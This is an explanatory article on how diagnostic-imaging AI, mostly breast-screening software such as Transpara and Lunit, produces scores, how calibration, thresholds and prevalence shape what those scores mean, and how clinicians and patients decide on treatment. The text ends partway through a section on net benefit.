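# Probabilistic AI outputs in diagnostic imaging and who decides on treatment

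## Who decides what between the scan and the treatment

Diagnostic imaging uses X-rays, ultrasound, CT and MRI scans to look for disease inside the body. Medicine uses artificial intelligence (AI) more in imaging than in any other area. By early 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared about 1,400 AI-enabled medical devices for sale, and Knowable Magazine reports that about three-quarters were for radiology. Most imaging software returns a number, a mark on the picture or a label such as "probably abnormal", rather than a treatment recommendation, and a clinician decides what happens to the patient.

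The phrase "a clinician decides" covers a series of decisions by different people, most of whom know something the previous person did not. Breast screening illustrates this well because national programmes publish their rules and figures. The English programme invites women from the age of 50 up to 71 for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, every three years. In 2024/25 it screened 2.15 million women and found 19,291 cancers, or 9 per 1,000, according to NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10-year high as thousands more cancers* (2026). NHS England's *Record breast screening level* (2025) reports that the year before, the programme sent 68,664 women for further tests and found cancer in 16,677 of them. About three in four of the women called back therefore did not have cancer.

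### One woman's route from mammogram to surgery

In breast screening, before any software runs, a mammographer takes the pictures and notes anything the woman reports or the mammographer sees, such as a lump, a change in the skin or nipple, or a bloody discharge. *Clinical guidance for breast cancer screening assessment*, which NHS England updated in January 2026, requires the service to have these notes available when someone reads the images. A woman with a worrying symptom may need further tests even if her mammogram looks normal.

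The software then gives the images a score, which rises with the suspicion of cancer but is not necessarily a probability. *Artificial Intelligence Algorithm for Subclinical Breast Cancer Detection* (Gjesvik, Moshina and colleagues, 2024) studied a program that scores each of the four images (two views of each breast) from 0 to 100, and used the highest as the score for the whole examination. Another program, Transpara, scores examinations from 1 to 10. The score depends on the software version as well as on the breast. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the mammogram of a 53-year-old woman with a four-millimetre tumour scored 5 under one version of Transpara and 10 under a later one. The service chooses a threshold, and the software flags examinations that score above it.

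A reader, who may be a radiologist, radiographer or other clinician, then interprets the woman's mammogram. *Risk of breast cancer after false‐positive results in mammographic screening* describes how, in Norway, two radiologists do this independently, with her earlier mammograms available for comparison. If either of them suspects something, a consensus meeting is held to decide whether to recall her for further tests. In England, the recall letter should not arrive on a Friday or at the weekend, when she could not reach the breast team.

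At the assessment clinic, one named person takes charge. England's *Clinical guidance for breast cancer screening assessment* calls this person the responsible assessor. The assessor is an accredited breast radiologist, consultant radiographer or breast clinician who chooses the tests and signs off the result. Patients have extra mammographic views, an examination by hand, usually an ultrasound and, if the abnormality is significant, a needle biopsy. If the assessor decides against a biopsy, a second responsible assessor should review the case before sign-off.

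A pathologist examines the biopsy tissue and reports what a mammogram cannot show: whether there is cancer, whether it is invasive, its subtype and grade, and which receptors it carries (receptors matter for the choice of drugs). According to the guidance, benign and malignant calcifications are hard to tell apart on a mammogram alone.

The service's multidisciplinary team, which meets at least weekly, then discusses every woman who has had a biopsy. The team checks whether the images, the physical findings and the pathology agree. If they do not, it may order another biopsy. It can return the woman to routine screening, refer her for treatment or for a larger tissue sample, or, in exceptional cases, bring her back for assessment within a year. England's *Breast screening care pathway* is a flow chart of yes/no questions in which a diagnosis of breast cancer leads to "Refer woman for treatment".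 The pathway ends there and has no question about which treatment she should have.

Choosing a treatment requires information about the patient that the scan doesn't provide. The referral to the surgeon must mention the woman's general health, any earlier breast surgery or radiotherapy, and anything that would get in the way of treatment. The guidance lists as examples a frozen shoulder (which makes it hard to position her for radiotherapy), a recent heart attack, and blood-thinning drugs. The specimen form describes a woman with two cancers in different parts of the left breast, one of them not yet invasive, who had cancer in the right breast ten years before. Her team advises removing the left breast because it has cancer in more than one place.

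The team only advises. A clinician and a specialist nurse tell the woman her diagnosis, and she and her surgeon decide on treatment. The surgeon cannot operate without her consent. Treatment varies even among women with the same diagnosis. The Northern Ireland Breast Screening Programme found invasive cancer in 468 women in 2023/24, of whom 387 had breast-conserving surgery, 61 had a mastectomy and 20 had no surgery (*BSP Annual Report 2023-24*, 2026). The summary does not give reasons, but some of the 20 may have been too ill for an operation and some may have declined one.

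### How often a flag is right

The usual measures of accuracy are easiest to see in real counts. Larsen and colleagues ran Transpara over 117,709 old screening examinations from two Norwegian centres. They knew which women had turned out to have cancer, either at that screening or within the following two years (doctors call the later group interval cancers). If a score of 10, the highest, counts as a flag, the newer version sorts the examinations like this:

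| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged (score 10) | 778 | 11,827 | 12,605 |
| Not flagged (score 1–9) | 159 | 104,945 | 105,104 |
| Total | 937 | 116,772 | 117,709 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients the software flags, here 778 of 937, or 83%. Specificity is the share of healthy patients it does not flag, here about 90%. Prevalence is the share of examined patients who have the disease, here 0.8%.

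Sensitivity and specificity measure how often the software is right among patients whose true condition is known. A clinician sees the software's result but doesn't know whether the patient has the disease, and so needs the predictive values. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the disease. Here it is 6%, or about one in sixteen, because the software flags 10% of a very large healthy group, which is far more people than the 83% it flags of a tiny diseased group. The negative predictive value, the share of unflagged patients who are free of the disease, is 99.85%.

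That last figure is less impressive than it sounds, because so few of the women had cancer that a program that flagged nobody would score 99.2% on the same examinations. Predictive values also change with prevalence. If the same software, with the same sensitivity and specificity, ran in a clinic where 20% of the women had cancer, it would flag 166 women with cancer and 81 without out of every 1,000, and two in three flags would be correct.

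Sensitivity also depends on whether interval cancers are counted, and a quoted figure means little without that information. The software gave a score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists found at screening, but to only 44.5% of the interval cancers. Some of the interval cancers were probably not visible at screening, so neither the software nor a radiologist could fairly be expected to catch them.

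### Radiologists grade their suspicion too

Graded, hedged output did not arrive with AI. American radiologists report mammograms in the categories of BI-RADS, a scale that ties each category to a likelihood of cancer and a next step. The current version appears in the American College of Radiology's *ACR BI-RADS® — Mammography Lexicon Summary Form* (2025):

| Category | Likelihood of cancer | Next step |
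| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 Incomplete | Not given | More imaging, or comparison with earlier mammograms |
| 1 Negative | Essentially 0% | Routine screening |
| 2 Benign | Essentially 0% | Routine screening |
| 3 Probably benign | Above 0%, up to 2% | Follow-up at six months, or continued surveillance |
| 4A Low suspicion | Above 2%, up to 10% | Biopsy |
| 4B Moderate suspicion | Above 10%, up to 50% | Biopsy |
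| 4C High suspicion | Above 50%, below 95% | Biopsy |
| 5 Highly suggestive of malignancy | 95% or more | Biopsy |
| 6 Known, biopsy-proven | Not given | Surgeon or oncologist; local treatment, usually surgery, when appropriate |

In the American College of Radiology's *ACR BI-RADS® v2025 Manual* (2025), the recommended next step is a biopsy whether a woman's chance of cancer is 3% or 97%. Treatment appears only in category 6, which has no likelihood attached because a pathologist has already confirmed the cancer. Even that category has become less directive, since the previous edition named surgical excision and the new wording allows for treatments that may not involve it.

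In *How Does ACR BI-RADS® v2025 Change the Radiologist's Approach?*, Kaplan and Aydemir (2026) explain that the 2025 version also lets a radiologist set the assessment and the recommendation independently, so two women in the same category can get different advice. They warn that this may make reports harder to compare between hospitals, and say that a doctor who pairs a suspicious category with cautious advice should write down why.

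The percentages match observed cancer rates fairly well for category 4A and less well for category 5. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* cites a single hospital where about 8.8% of 1,083 category 4A biopsies found cancer, which is inside the stated range. Kaplan and Aydemir cite a large series in which 81% of category 5 findings were cancer. They take this as support for the ranges, though 81% is well short of 95%. Human grades, like software scores, need to be checked against patient outcomes.

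Norway's national programme, BreastScreen Norway, uses a different scale. Each of the two radiologists scores each breast 1 for normal, 2 for probably benign, 3 for intermediate suspicion, 4 for probably malignant or 5 for high suspicion. A score of 2 or higher from either radiologist sends the examination to the consensus meeting. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI in screen-reading* reports that in 2024, 7.2% of examinations went to consensus, the programme recalled 3.2% of women, and screening detected cancer in 0.63%.

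"Probably benign" is a score of 2 in Norway, where colleagues then discuss the mammogram within the screening round. In the United States it is a 3 and leads to a repeat examination in six months. Radiologists there may use the category only after a full work-up, never on a screening mammogram. Anyone who sees "probably normal" on a screen therefore needs to know which scale it comes from and what the service does next.

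### The jobs that software can do

Software can enter this chain in four roles. In the oldest, computer-aided detection (CADe), the program marks a region of the image and the reader judges whether it matters. In the second, computer-aided diagnosis (CADx), the program also rates how likely the marked finding is to be malignant. Vara, a Berlin company whose software many German screening centres use, says that almost all modern breast AI has worked in this second role.

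The third role is sorting the worklist (computer-aided triage, or CADt), in which the software moves flagged scans up the radiologist's queue. *Applying queueing theory to evaluate wait-time-savings of triage algorithms* dates the first such device in the United States to 2018. That device looks for signs of a blocked large artery in the brain, a kind of stroke in which minutes of delay matter. *The clinician-AI interface* found that, of 104 FDA-cleared products for image interpretation, more were for triage than for all other uses combined. Most of the triage products classify the whole scan without marking a location on it.

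The fourth role is autonomous reporting, in which software issues a result on an examination that no clinician has read. In September 2026, Vara announced European certification for software that does this for screening mammograms it classifies as clearly normal.

One program can do several of these jobs at once. In MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial, Transpara sent low- and intermediate-risk mammograms to one reader and high-risk ones to two, and it also supported the radiologists as they read. ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, used different software as a third reader beside two radiologists who could not see its results. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how a score above a set level sent the examination to the consensus meeting even if both radiologists had judged it normal. A program's role depends on how a service uses its score within the device's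 intended use, which is the purpose, users and patients for which the maker may legally market it.

### Four meanings of "initiate"

People who ask whether AI should "initiate" care may mean any of four acts. The mildest is raising an alert, which gets a case seen sooner or by more people but leaves the decision to a human. The stroke software does this, as did the third reader in ScreenTrustCAD. A false alert takes up reading time and may delay someone else's scan.

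Issuing a report goes further, because others act on it. An abnormal report leads to more tests, which give more people a chance to catch a mistake. A normal report ends the process until the next screening invitation, two years later in Norway and three in England. The counts from Larsen and colleagues give a rough estimate of how many cancers software could miss this way. If it had reported every examination with a score of 7 or less as normal, that would have covered 80,483 examinations, about two-thirds of the total. Of these, 77 were from women who had cancer then or within two years. The radiologists had also missed 67 of those 77, so the software would have missed ten cancers that they found.

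The third step is ordering the next test. A recall letter or a biopsy request means at least an anxious week for the patient, and possibly a needle biopsy. In the English and Norwegian programmes, people make these decisions, though they may be reviewing a case because of its AI score.

The fourth is starting treatment with surgery, drugs or radiotherapy. None of the four device roles includes this. In breast screening, treatment starts only after a pathologist's diagnosis, the team's advice and the woman's consent.

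## How software turns an image into "probably normal" or "probably abnormal"

Lunit INSIGHT MMG, a mammography program from the South Korean company Lunit, is a useful example of how software arrives at a score because several research groups have published its scores alongside the patients' outcomes. The FDA (2021) cleared it as software that helps doctors detect and diagnose suspected cancers. *K260320 Lunit INSIGHT MMG (v1.1.10)* (510k Database, 2026) lists a newer version, cleared in April 2026, but the published studies mostly concern older ones.

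### Where the right answers come from

A neural network learns from images that already have an answer, called a label. For cancer, the best label is a biopsy result. Lunit (2026) says in a sales leaflet that it trained its breast software on more than 3.3 million images, with biopsy as the reference and cancer in over 30% of cases. According to Innolitics (2021), whose website summarises FDA files, the training data included cancers, benign lesions and normal tissue.

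A cancer rate of 30% in the training data is about fifty times the rate in screening. Developers add the extra cancer cases because, without them, a network could be right more than 99% of the time by calling everybody healthy. The extra cases make training easier, but they also affect what the score means.

Doctors don't normally biopsy a breast that looks normal, so researchers usually label a woman "healthy" after a period in which no cancer is found. They disagree about how long that period should be. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2025), in *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*, accepted a normal follow-up at three years. Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026), in *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, required two further negative screening rounds, which meant up to six years. With a short wait, some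 women are labelled healthy while a cancer is growing, but with a long one, the software can be marked wrong for missing a cancer that wasn't there at the time of the mammogram.

Earlier radiology reports are a third, inexpensive source of labels because hospitals have millions of them. The South Korean company Deepnoid trained its chest X-ray program M4CXR on more than 10 million X-rays and reports, according to Herald Business' *딥노이드 “생성형 의료AI 상용화 시작”*. But a report contains only what the radiologist noticed. If the radiologist overlooked a nodule, the X-ray is labeled "clear", and training rewards the network for giving the same wrong answer.

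### From raw output to a score

The network passes the image through many layers of arithmetic and ends with a raw number, *z*, which can be anything from a large negative to a large positive value. Lunit's program is proprietary and its exact formula may differ, but the standard way to turn *z* into a value between 0 and 1 is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A raw output of 0 becomes 0.5, −3 becomes about 0.05, and 1.9 becomes 0.87. If the software multiplies by 100, the reader sees 87.

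During training, the developer's program compares each *p* with the label and applies a penalty of −ln(*p*) if the image shows cancer and −ln(1 − *p*) if it doesn't. For example, the penalty for an output of 0.87 is 0.14 if the image shows cancer and 2.04 if it shows a healthy breast. The program then repeatedly adjusts the network to lower the total penalty.

This penalty gives some basis for reading the score as a probability. Suppose the network gives 100 similar training images the same score, p, and 30 of them show cancer. The total penalty for the group is −30 ln(p) − 70 ln(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.30. So training pushes the output towards the share of cancers among similar images in the training data. But cancer is far more common in the training data than among women who come for screening.

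A mammogram usually gets several scores, one for each suspicious region, and the software has to combine them. According to Innolitics' summary, Lunit gives each breast its highest region score. Taib and colleagues show a cancer that scored 83 in the angled view and 90 in the view from above, and they counted it as 90. iCAD's ProFound AI software instead computes a "Certainty of Finding" score for each detection and a separate "Case Score" for the examination (iCAD, 2023).

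Taking the highest score makes sense for cancer, since nine normal regions do nothing to make a tenth one safe. The cost is that a false alarm anywhere is enough to flag the whole examination. If each of the four images had an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, the software would flag about 8% of healthy women. (Images of the same woman resemble one another, so the real effect is smaller.)

A program or a human reader can also flag a breast that has cancer but mark a harmless spot in it. Taib and colleagues checked for this in a study that Lunit funded but took no part in. They used images of 1,200 breasts from the quality assurance test that British screening readers take. Lunit's program flagged 88.7% of the breasts with cancer. When the mark also had to be on the cancer, it found 87.5% of the cancers. The average human reader's rate fell further, from 87.5% to 83.2%.

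### Setting the threshold

Lunit's program draws a coloured map over regions that score 10 or more. It marks nothing below that, so a region with a score of 9 looks the same as one with a score of 0. Martiniussen and colleagues also used a research model from the Norwegian Computing Center that draws a square on each view and colours it green, yellow, orange or red as the risk passes each higher threshold.

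Lunit, the developer, recommends a default recall threshold of 10, but a screening service or research team can choose another. Taib and colleagues tried several. At 10, the program flagged 282 of the 318 breasts with cancer and 111 of the 882 without. At 4.5, where its specificity matched that of the average human reader, it flagged 293 with cancer and about 184 without. The lower threshold found 11 more cancers but produced about 73 more false alarms, or roughly seven for each additional cancer.

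The figure of seven false alarms per extra cancer comes from a test in which 27% of the breasts had cancer. If 10,000 women were screened and 60 had cancer, treating each woman as one breast for simplicity, the same changes in sensitivity and specificity would find two more cancers and flag about 820 more healthy women. That is around 400 false alarms per extra cancer. The test used deliberately difficult mammograms, so the true figure for screening is probably lower, but it would have to fall almost sixtyfold to reach seven.

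Researchers often use a formula to choose the threshold. In *Optimizing Artificial Intelligence Thresholds for Mammographic Lesion Detection*, Han, Yun and colleagues (2025) ran Lunit's program on 194 lesions from a South Korean clinic. Radiologists had put all of them in BI-RADS category 4 (suspicious), and biopsy or surgery had found cancer in 88. The researchers used Youden's index to find the threshold with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. That threshold was 63, with 72% sensitivity and 95% specificity. When they gave more weight to sensitivity, they chose 35, with 80% sensitivity and 78% specificity. For these lesions, raising the threshold from 35 to 63 would miss about seven more cancers and avoid about 18 false alarms.

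Youden's index weights sensitivity and specificity equally. There is no medical reason for this weighting, which ignores how many patients are healthy and how much worse a missed cancer is than an unnecessary biopsy. Han and colleagues list earlier mammography studies with thresholds of 30.4, 34.5 and 62, so published "optimal" thresholds are not much help to a hospital choosing its own.

The same cut-off can produce a different balance of sensitivity and specificity in a related product. Lunit's program for tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that produces images of slices through the breast, has a default cut-off of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Innolitics' *Lunit INSIGHT DBT (V1.2)* reports a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 78% at that setting, on 3,277 American examinations.

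Another option is to fix the percentage of examinations flagged instead of the cutoff score. Martiniussen and colleagues defined a high score as one in the top 5%, which means 500 flags per 10,000 examinations. A service that does this knows its workload in advance and is less affected by an update that shifts all the scores.

### What the high scores were in Norway

Martiniussen and colleagues ran Lunit's program and the Norwegian research model on screening examinations from one hospital between 2008 and 2018. Of the 129,385 examinations left after exclusions, 739 had led to a cancer diagnosis at screening and 208 came before an interval cancer, together 0.7% of the total. Among the examinations with the highest 5% of scores, just over one in ten showed cancer, more than ten times the overall rate. Slightly less than 90% of these high scores were false alarms.

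Two radiologists then reviewed 240 examinations that both programs had put in their top 5%. The team had deliberately chosen 120 with cancer and 120 without. Calcifications alone (specks of calcium, which are common in healthy breasts) accounted for 72% of the features that Lunit's program marked in the women without cancer, but only 25% of the cancers. A mass with spiky edges was the most common appearance among the cancers, at 29%, and did not occur among the false alarms. A radiologist who looks at the marked feature can therefore learn something that the score does not show.

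Earlier mammograms help too. The two radiologists called 56 of 60 false alarms normal when they had the woman's previous images. When they didn't, they called 35 of 60 normal and most of the rest "probably benign". Knowing that none of these women had cancer will have made them more relaxed, but they knew this for both groups. Neither program could compare a mammogram with an earlier one, so some of the false alarms may have been specks that had looked the same for years, which are less worrying than new ones.

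### Good ranking and true probabilities

Studies usually summarize the performance of imaging software with the area under the curve (AUC). AUC measures discrimination, the chance that a randomly chosen case with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen case without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. In the test by Taib and colleagues, Lunit's program had an AUC of 0.942, compared with an average of 0.878 for the human readers.

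The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing every score by ten, so that 87 becomes 8.7, doesn't change it. Even a high AUC therefore can't show that a score of 87 means an 87% chance of cancer. That depends on calibration, and a program can have a high AUC but poor calibration, or the reverse.

Makers and users describe these scores in ways that blur the difference between a score and a probability. iCAD calls its scores "relative scores" that express the algorithm's confidence, yet prints them on a scale from 0% to 100%. *Contrast-Enhanced Mammography and Deep Learning-Derived Malignancy Scoring in Breast Cancer* (Ferenčaba, Galić and colleagues, 2026) describes the same product's scores as an estimated probability of malignancy. Among the study's patients, whom doctors had called back after an abnormal screening mammogram, the median score was 70% for malignant lesions and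 38% for benign ones. Those medians are evidence that the software ranks lesions usefully (the AUC was 0.744), but not that 38 out of 100 lesions with a score of 38% are cancer. Lunit's leaflet says that its score shows confidence and not severity, but readers could still mistake that confidence for the probability of cancer. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, wants trainees to learn that an output of 87 is not an 87% chance of malignancy.

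To measure calibration, a hospital takes patients whose images were not used to develop the network, waits for their outcomes and groups them by predicted probability. If 1,000 women had a predicted chance of about 4% and 40 of them turned out to have cancer, the prediction was right for that group. If 80 did, the predicted chance was half the actual rate. A reliability diagram plots predicted against observed rates, and the points for a well-calibrated network lie along the diagonal.

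Calibration is hard to check when a disease is rare. Even if 4% is exactly right, the number of cancers in that group of 1,000 could range from about 28 to 52 by chance alone. Single-number summaries can also mislead. The Brier score averages the squared gap between each prediction and the outcome (1 for cancer, 0 for none), so zero is perfect. At a prevalence of 0.6%, a program that gave every woman a 0.6% chance would score 0.006, which is close to perfect, but it would be useless for choosing whom to recall.

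Repairing calibration is easier than measuring it. A common method, Platt scaling, keeps the network and replaces the last step with

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a·z + b)))

The hospital or developer chooses *a* and *b* to fit the observed outcomes. A value of *a* below 1 makes the predictions less extreme, which corrects a program whose high probabilities are too high and whose low ones are too low. Changing *b* moves all the predictions up or down. Isotonic regression is more flexible. It replaces each score with the cancer rate observed among cases with similar scores, constrained so that the rate never falls as the score rises.

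Neither method makes the software better at telling cancer from healthy tissue, because neither ranks a lower-scoring patient above a higher-scoring one. Someone also has to redo the conversion when the software changes. The Norwegian woman's tumour scored 5 under one version of Transpara and 10 under the next, so each version would need its own conversion.

### The same label in two clinics

Predictive values change with prevalence, so the same label can indicate a different chance of disease in two places. For example, a program with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 93% might show "probably abnormal" above its threshold and "probably normal" below it. It could be used on 10,000 people in a screening programme where 0.6% have the disease, and on 10,000 in a specialist clinic where 20% do.

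| | Screening (0.6%) | Specialist clinic (20%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People with the disease | 60 | 2,000 |
| "Probably abnormal", all | about 750 | 2,360 |
| "Probably abnormal", with the disease | 54 (7.2%) | 1,800 (76%) |
| "Probably normal", all | about 9,250 | 7,640 |
| "Probably normal", with the disease | 6 (0.06%) | 200 (2.6%) |

In the specialist clinic, both labels are true in the ordinary sense of the words. In the screening programme, "probably abnormal" is false, because 93% of the people who get that label are healthy, even though they are twelve times as likely to be ill as they were before the scan.

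The "probably normal" label also covers very different risks, as the other column shows. One in 38 of the clinic's patients with that label (2.6%) has the disease, compared with about 1 in 1,500 screened women with the same label. If the disease were breast cancer, a 2.6% chance would fall in BI-RADS category 4A, for which American guidance recommends a biopsy.

### Correcting a probability for prevalence

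A calibrated probability is also tied to the group in which somebody calibrated it. To move it to a new group, convert probabilities to odds, which are the chance of having the disease divided by the chance of not having it:

new odds = old odds × (new prior odds / old prior odds)

The prior odds are the odds of cancer before anyone looks at the image, so they come from the prevalence. Suppose a developer has calibrated a program properly on a test set in which half the patients had cancer, and it gives a woman an 87% probability of cancer. Her odds are 0.87 / 0.13, or 6.69. In the test set, the prior odds were 0.5 / 0.5, or 1. At a screening prevalence of 0.6%, they are 0.006 / 0.994, or 0.00604. Multiplying 6.69 by the ratio of the new prior odds to the old, 0.00604 / 1, gives odds of 0.0404, or a probability of about 3.9%.

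So a calibrated 87% becomes 3.9% in screening, even though the image and the software are the same. In a clinic where 20% of patients have cancer, the same calculation gives 63%. If 30% of the original test set had cancer instead of half, the screening figure would be 8.6%. Correcting the raw output from a half-diseased set to screening means subtracting 5.1 from *z*, an adjustment that *b* makes in Platt scaling.

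The formula assumes that diseased images look the same in both places and that healthy images do too, but this is often untrue. Women who come to a clinic with a lump tend to have larger tumours than women whose cancer is found at screening, and another hospital's machine may produce slightly different pictures.

The South Korean figures let one test the assumption on real patients. Radiologists had split the 194 lesions into a less suspicious group (BI-RADS 4A, with cancer in 22%) and a more suspicious one (4B and 4C, with cancer in 60%). From the totals that Han and colleagues give, the cancers fall out like this:

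| | Score below 35 | Score of 35 or more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BI-RADS 4A | 10 of 60 (17%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |
| BI-RADS 4B or 4C | 8 of 41 (20%) | 63 of 77 (82%) |

Among lesions scoring 35 or more, 82% were cancer in one group and 44% in the 4A group. When the 82% is corrected for the lower prevalence of cancer in 4A, the formula predicts 46%, close to the observed 44%, though 16 lesions is a small number. The formula does badly for scores below 35, where it predicts that 4% of 4A lesions would be cancer and 17% were.

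The likely reason is that the cancers in 4A were harder for both the software and the radiologist to see. Lunit's program gave a score of 35 or more to 63 of the 71 cancers in the suspicious group but only 7 of the 17 in 4A. Correcting for prevalence can't fix that difference, so the hospital would need outcomes from its own 4A patients.

### Reports in prose

Some newer software drafts the radiology report. It may state "small left pneumothorax" (air that has leaked around the lung) without a score.

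Software can produce such a sentence in two ways. In the first, it detects findings one by one, as older programs do, and a reporting system turns the list into text. a2z-Drafter works like this on CT scans. Its maker, a2z Radiology AI (2026), says that it detects 182 findings and gives each one a priority category, which indicates how urgent the finding is, not how likely it is to be real. The company adds that a provider's reporting system can use the list to prepare a draft for the radiologist to review. Each finding still has one or more thresholds, but a reader of the finished sentence can't tell whether the finding passed narrowly or easily.

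In the second, a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text together, writes the observations itself. It builds each sentence piece by piece, choosing each piece according to how probable it is after the ones before. These probabilities are about wording, so if the model learned from old reports, a phrase such as "cannot exclude pneumonia" reflects how often radiologists wrote it about similar images, which may differ greatly from how often those patients had pneumonia. A draft that doesn't mention a nodule is also ambiguous, because the model may have found no trace of one or may have come close to mentioning it.

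Regulators have let few of these products into routine use. The FDA gives some of them "Breakthrough" status, which speeds up review but does not permit sale. According to *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), a release from one of the companies, only 16% of devices with that status have won marketing authorisation. The chest X-ray product described in Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) does have FDA clearance. It is also built on a foundation model (a large general-purpose network), but it marks suspected abnormalities on the image, as older software does.

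| Product | Output | Status in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepHealth Chest XRay | Marks on chest X-rays | FDA-cleared |
| a2z-Drafter | List of CT findings for a draft report | Certified in the EU (Class IIb); not FDA-cleared |
| Deepnoid M4CXR | Preliminary chest X-ray report | Approved in South Korea |
| Aidoc First Read | Draft report | Investigational; not FDA-cleared |
| Harrison.ai draft reporting | Draft report | Investigational; not FDA-cleared |
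| Cognita models | Written observations for a draft report | Investigational; in use under a research protocol |

The boundary is not completely sharp. The FDA cleared version 1.2 of Lunit's tomosynthesis program in March 2026, and Innolitics lists optional pre-populated reports among the program's outputs, along with the usual scores.

Nearly all the evidence on drafting comes from the companies that make the software. Harrison.ai reports that drafts cut reporting time by 49% in a pilot study and, in an internal test, contained 63% of the abnormalities that an unaided radiologist had missed. Aidoc (2026) says its Breakthrough status covers four life-threatening findings on chest X-rays. Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026) describes Aidoc's preliminary study of more than 20,000 examinations. Other radiologists, who did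 not know which reports had started as drafts, found discrepancies in 2.4% of CT reports written with the software and 4.4% of those written without it.

The largest figures come from Mosaic Clinical Technologies' *Vision-Language Model-Powered Radiology Shows Gains in Detection and Efficiency*, which describes an internal study of 237,905 old examinations. Mosaic, which owns Cognita, says the models raised detection by about 40% on average across 50 conditions. Expert panels confirmed the extra findings, but they reviewed a sample of cases in which the software or the original radiologist had reported something, so an abnormality that both missed would not appear in the results. The 40% counts only what the software added, though the company says serious errors were no more common in the software's drafts than in the radiologists' own reports.

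The methods above can check a score against outcomes, but written text has no threshold to adjust and no single sensitivity. In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI, with comments due by 19 October. One idea in the paper is to assess these devices somewhat like trainee doctors, first on benchmark tests and then in clinical use.

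## Why a probability of disease does not settle treatment

When a well-calibrated program gives two patients the same 30% probability of disease, it can still be right to treat only one of them, because the decision also depends on how much the treatment helps people who have the disease and how much it harms people who don't. Pauker and Kassirer combined these quantities in a formula in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1975. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues count it among the most important advances in medical decision-making in *The threshold model revisited* (2018), but add that few clinicians use it, partly because its results often seem implausible compared with what doctors do.

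### The treatment threshold

The formula starts from four possible outcomes, because the patient either has the disease or doesn't, and the doctor either treats or doesn't. Each outcome has a utility, a number for how good or bad it is.

| | Disease | No disease |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Treat | U1 | U2 |
| Don't treat | U3 | U4 |

If the probability of disease is *p*, treating has an average utility of p × U1 + (1 − p) × U2, and not treating has p × U3 + (1 − p) × U4. The benefit of treating a sick patient, B, is U1 − U3. The harm of treating a healthy one, H, is U4 − U2. Treating is the better choice when

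p × B > (1 − p) × H

which is the same as

p > H / (H + B)

The right-hand side is the treatment threshold. It depends only on the ratio of H to B, so any unit works as long as it is the same for both.

The formula works for any action, including a biopsy. In one invented example, a needle biopsy has a harm of 1 for a woman without cancer, and finding a cancer has a benefit of 49, so the threshold is 1/50, or 2%. In another, a major operation for a slow-growing disease has a harm of 19 and a benefit of 1, so the threshold is 19/20, or 95%. A patient with a 60% probability of disease should have the biopsy but not, on that evidence alone, the operation.

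In BI-RADS, "probably benign" covers findings with up to a 2% chance of cancer, and biopsy is recommended above that. Applying that threshold literally means accepting up to 49 unnecessary biopsies for each cancer found, whether or not the scale's designers considered this tradeoff.

The threshold also depends on how well the treatment works. The original formula covers only the risk of a wrong diagnosis, and *Threshold analysis in the presence of both the diagnostic and the therapeutic risk* (2017) extends it to treatments that sometimes fail. In the simplest case, a treatment with H = 1 and B = 4 has a threshold of 20%. If it works in only half of the sick patients, B falls to 2 and the threshold rises to 33%.

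### When another test is worth doing

The 1975 formula assumes that no more information is available. Pauker and Kassirer dropped that assumption in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), which has two thresholds instead of one. Testing makes sense only when the probability of disease falls between them. If the probability is lower, the doctor should do nothing, and if it is higher, the doctor should treat without testing.

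Both thresholds come from comparing averages, as before. Let T be the harm of the test itself. Compared with doing nothing, testing gains B for every sick patient it detects and loses H for every healthy patient it wrongly sends for treatment, and everyone pays T. It breaks even at

testing threshold = ((1 − specificity) × H + T) / ((1 − specificity) × H + sensitivity × B)

Compared with treating everyone, testing spares most of the healthy patients but misses some of the sick ones. It breaks even at

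test-treatment threshold = (specificity × H − T) / (specificity × H + (1 − sensitivity) × B)

For the invented operation, H = 19 and B = 1. If a biopsy does 0.02 units of harm, finds 97% of cancers and wrongly reports cancer in one healthy patient per thousand, the thresholds are 3.9% and 99.7%. A surgeon would therefore want a biopsy even for a patient with a 97% chance of cancer, which BI-RADS also recommends. The one false result per thousand raises the lower threshold, for testing, considerably because the operation is so harmful to a healthy person. With a perfect biopsy, that threshold would be 2%.

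An accurate test can therefore be useless. The National Academies give the example of a patient whose probability of disease will be 98% if an exercise test is abnormal and 76% if it is normal. If the treatment threshold were 50%, the patient would get treatment either way, so there would be no reason to do the test.

The 1980 formulas treat a test result as positive or negative, with a fixed sensitivity and specificity, but imaging software gives a score, and the user can move the cut-off. Mungan's *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* shows that assuming a fixed cut-off leads to too little testing, because the best cut-off varies with the patient's probability of disease before the test. If that probability is very low, for example, a test that isn't worth doing at its standard cut-off may be worth doing at a higher one, with the doctor acting only on the most suspicious scores.

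### Net benefit

A hospital that is considering a program needs to know whether acting on its flags would do more good than harm across all its patients. Vickers and Elkin introduced a measure for this in 2006, called net benefit. It subtracts the false positives from the true positives, after discounting the false positives according to the threshold *t*:

net benefit = true positives / n − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)

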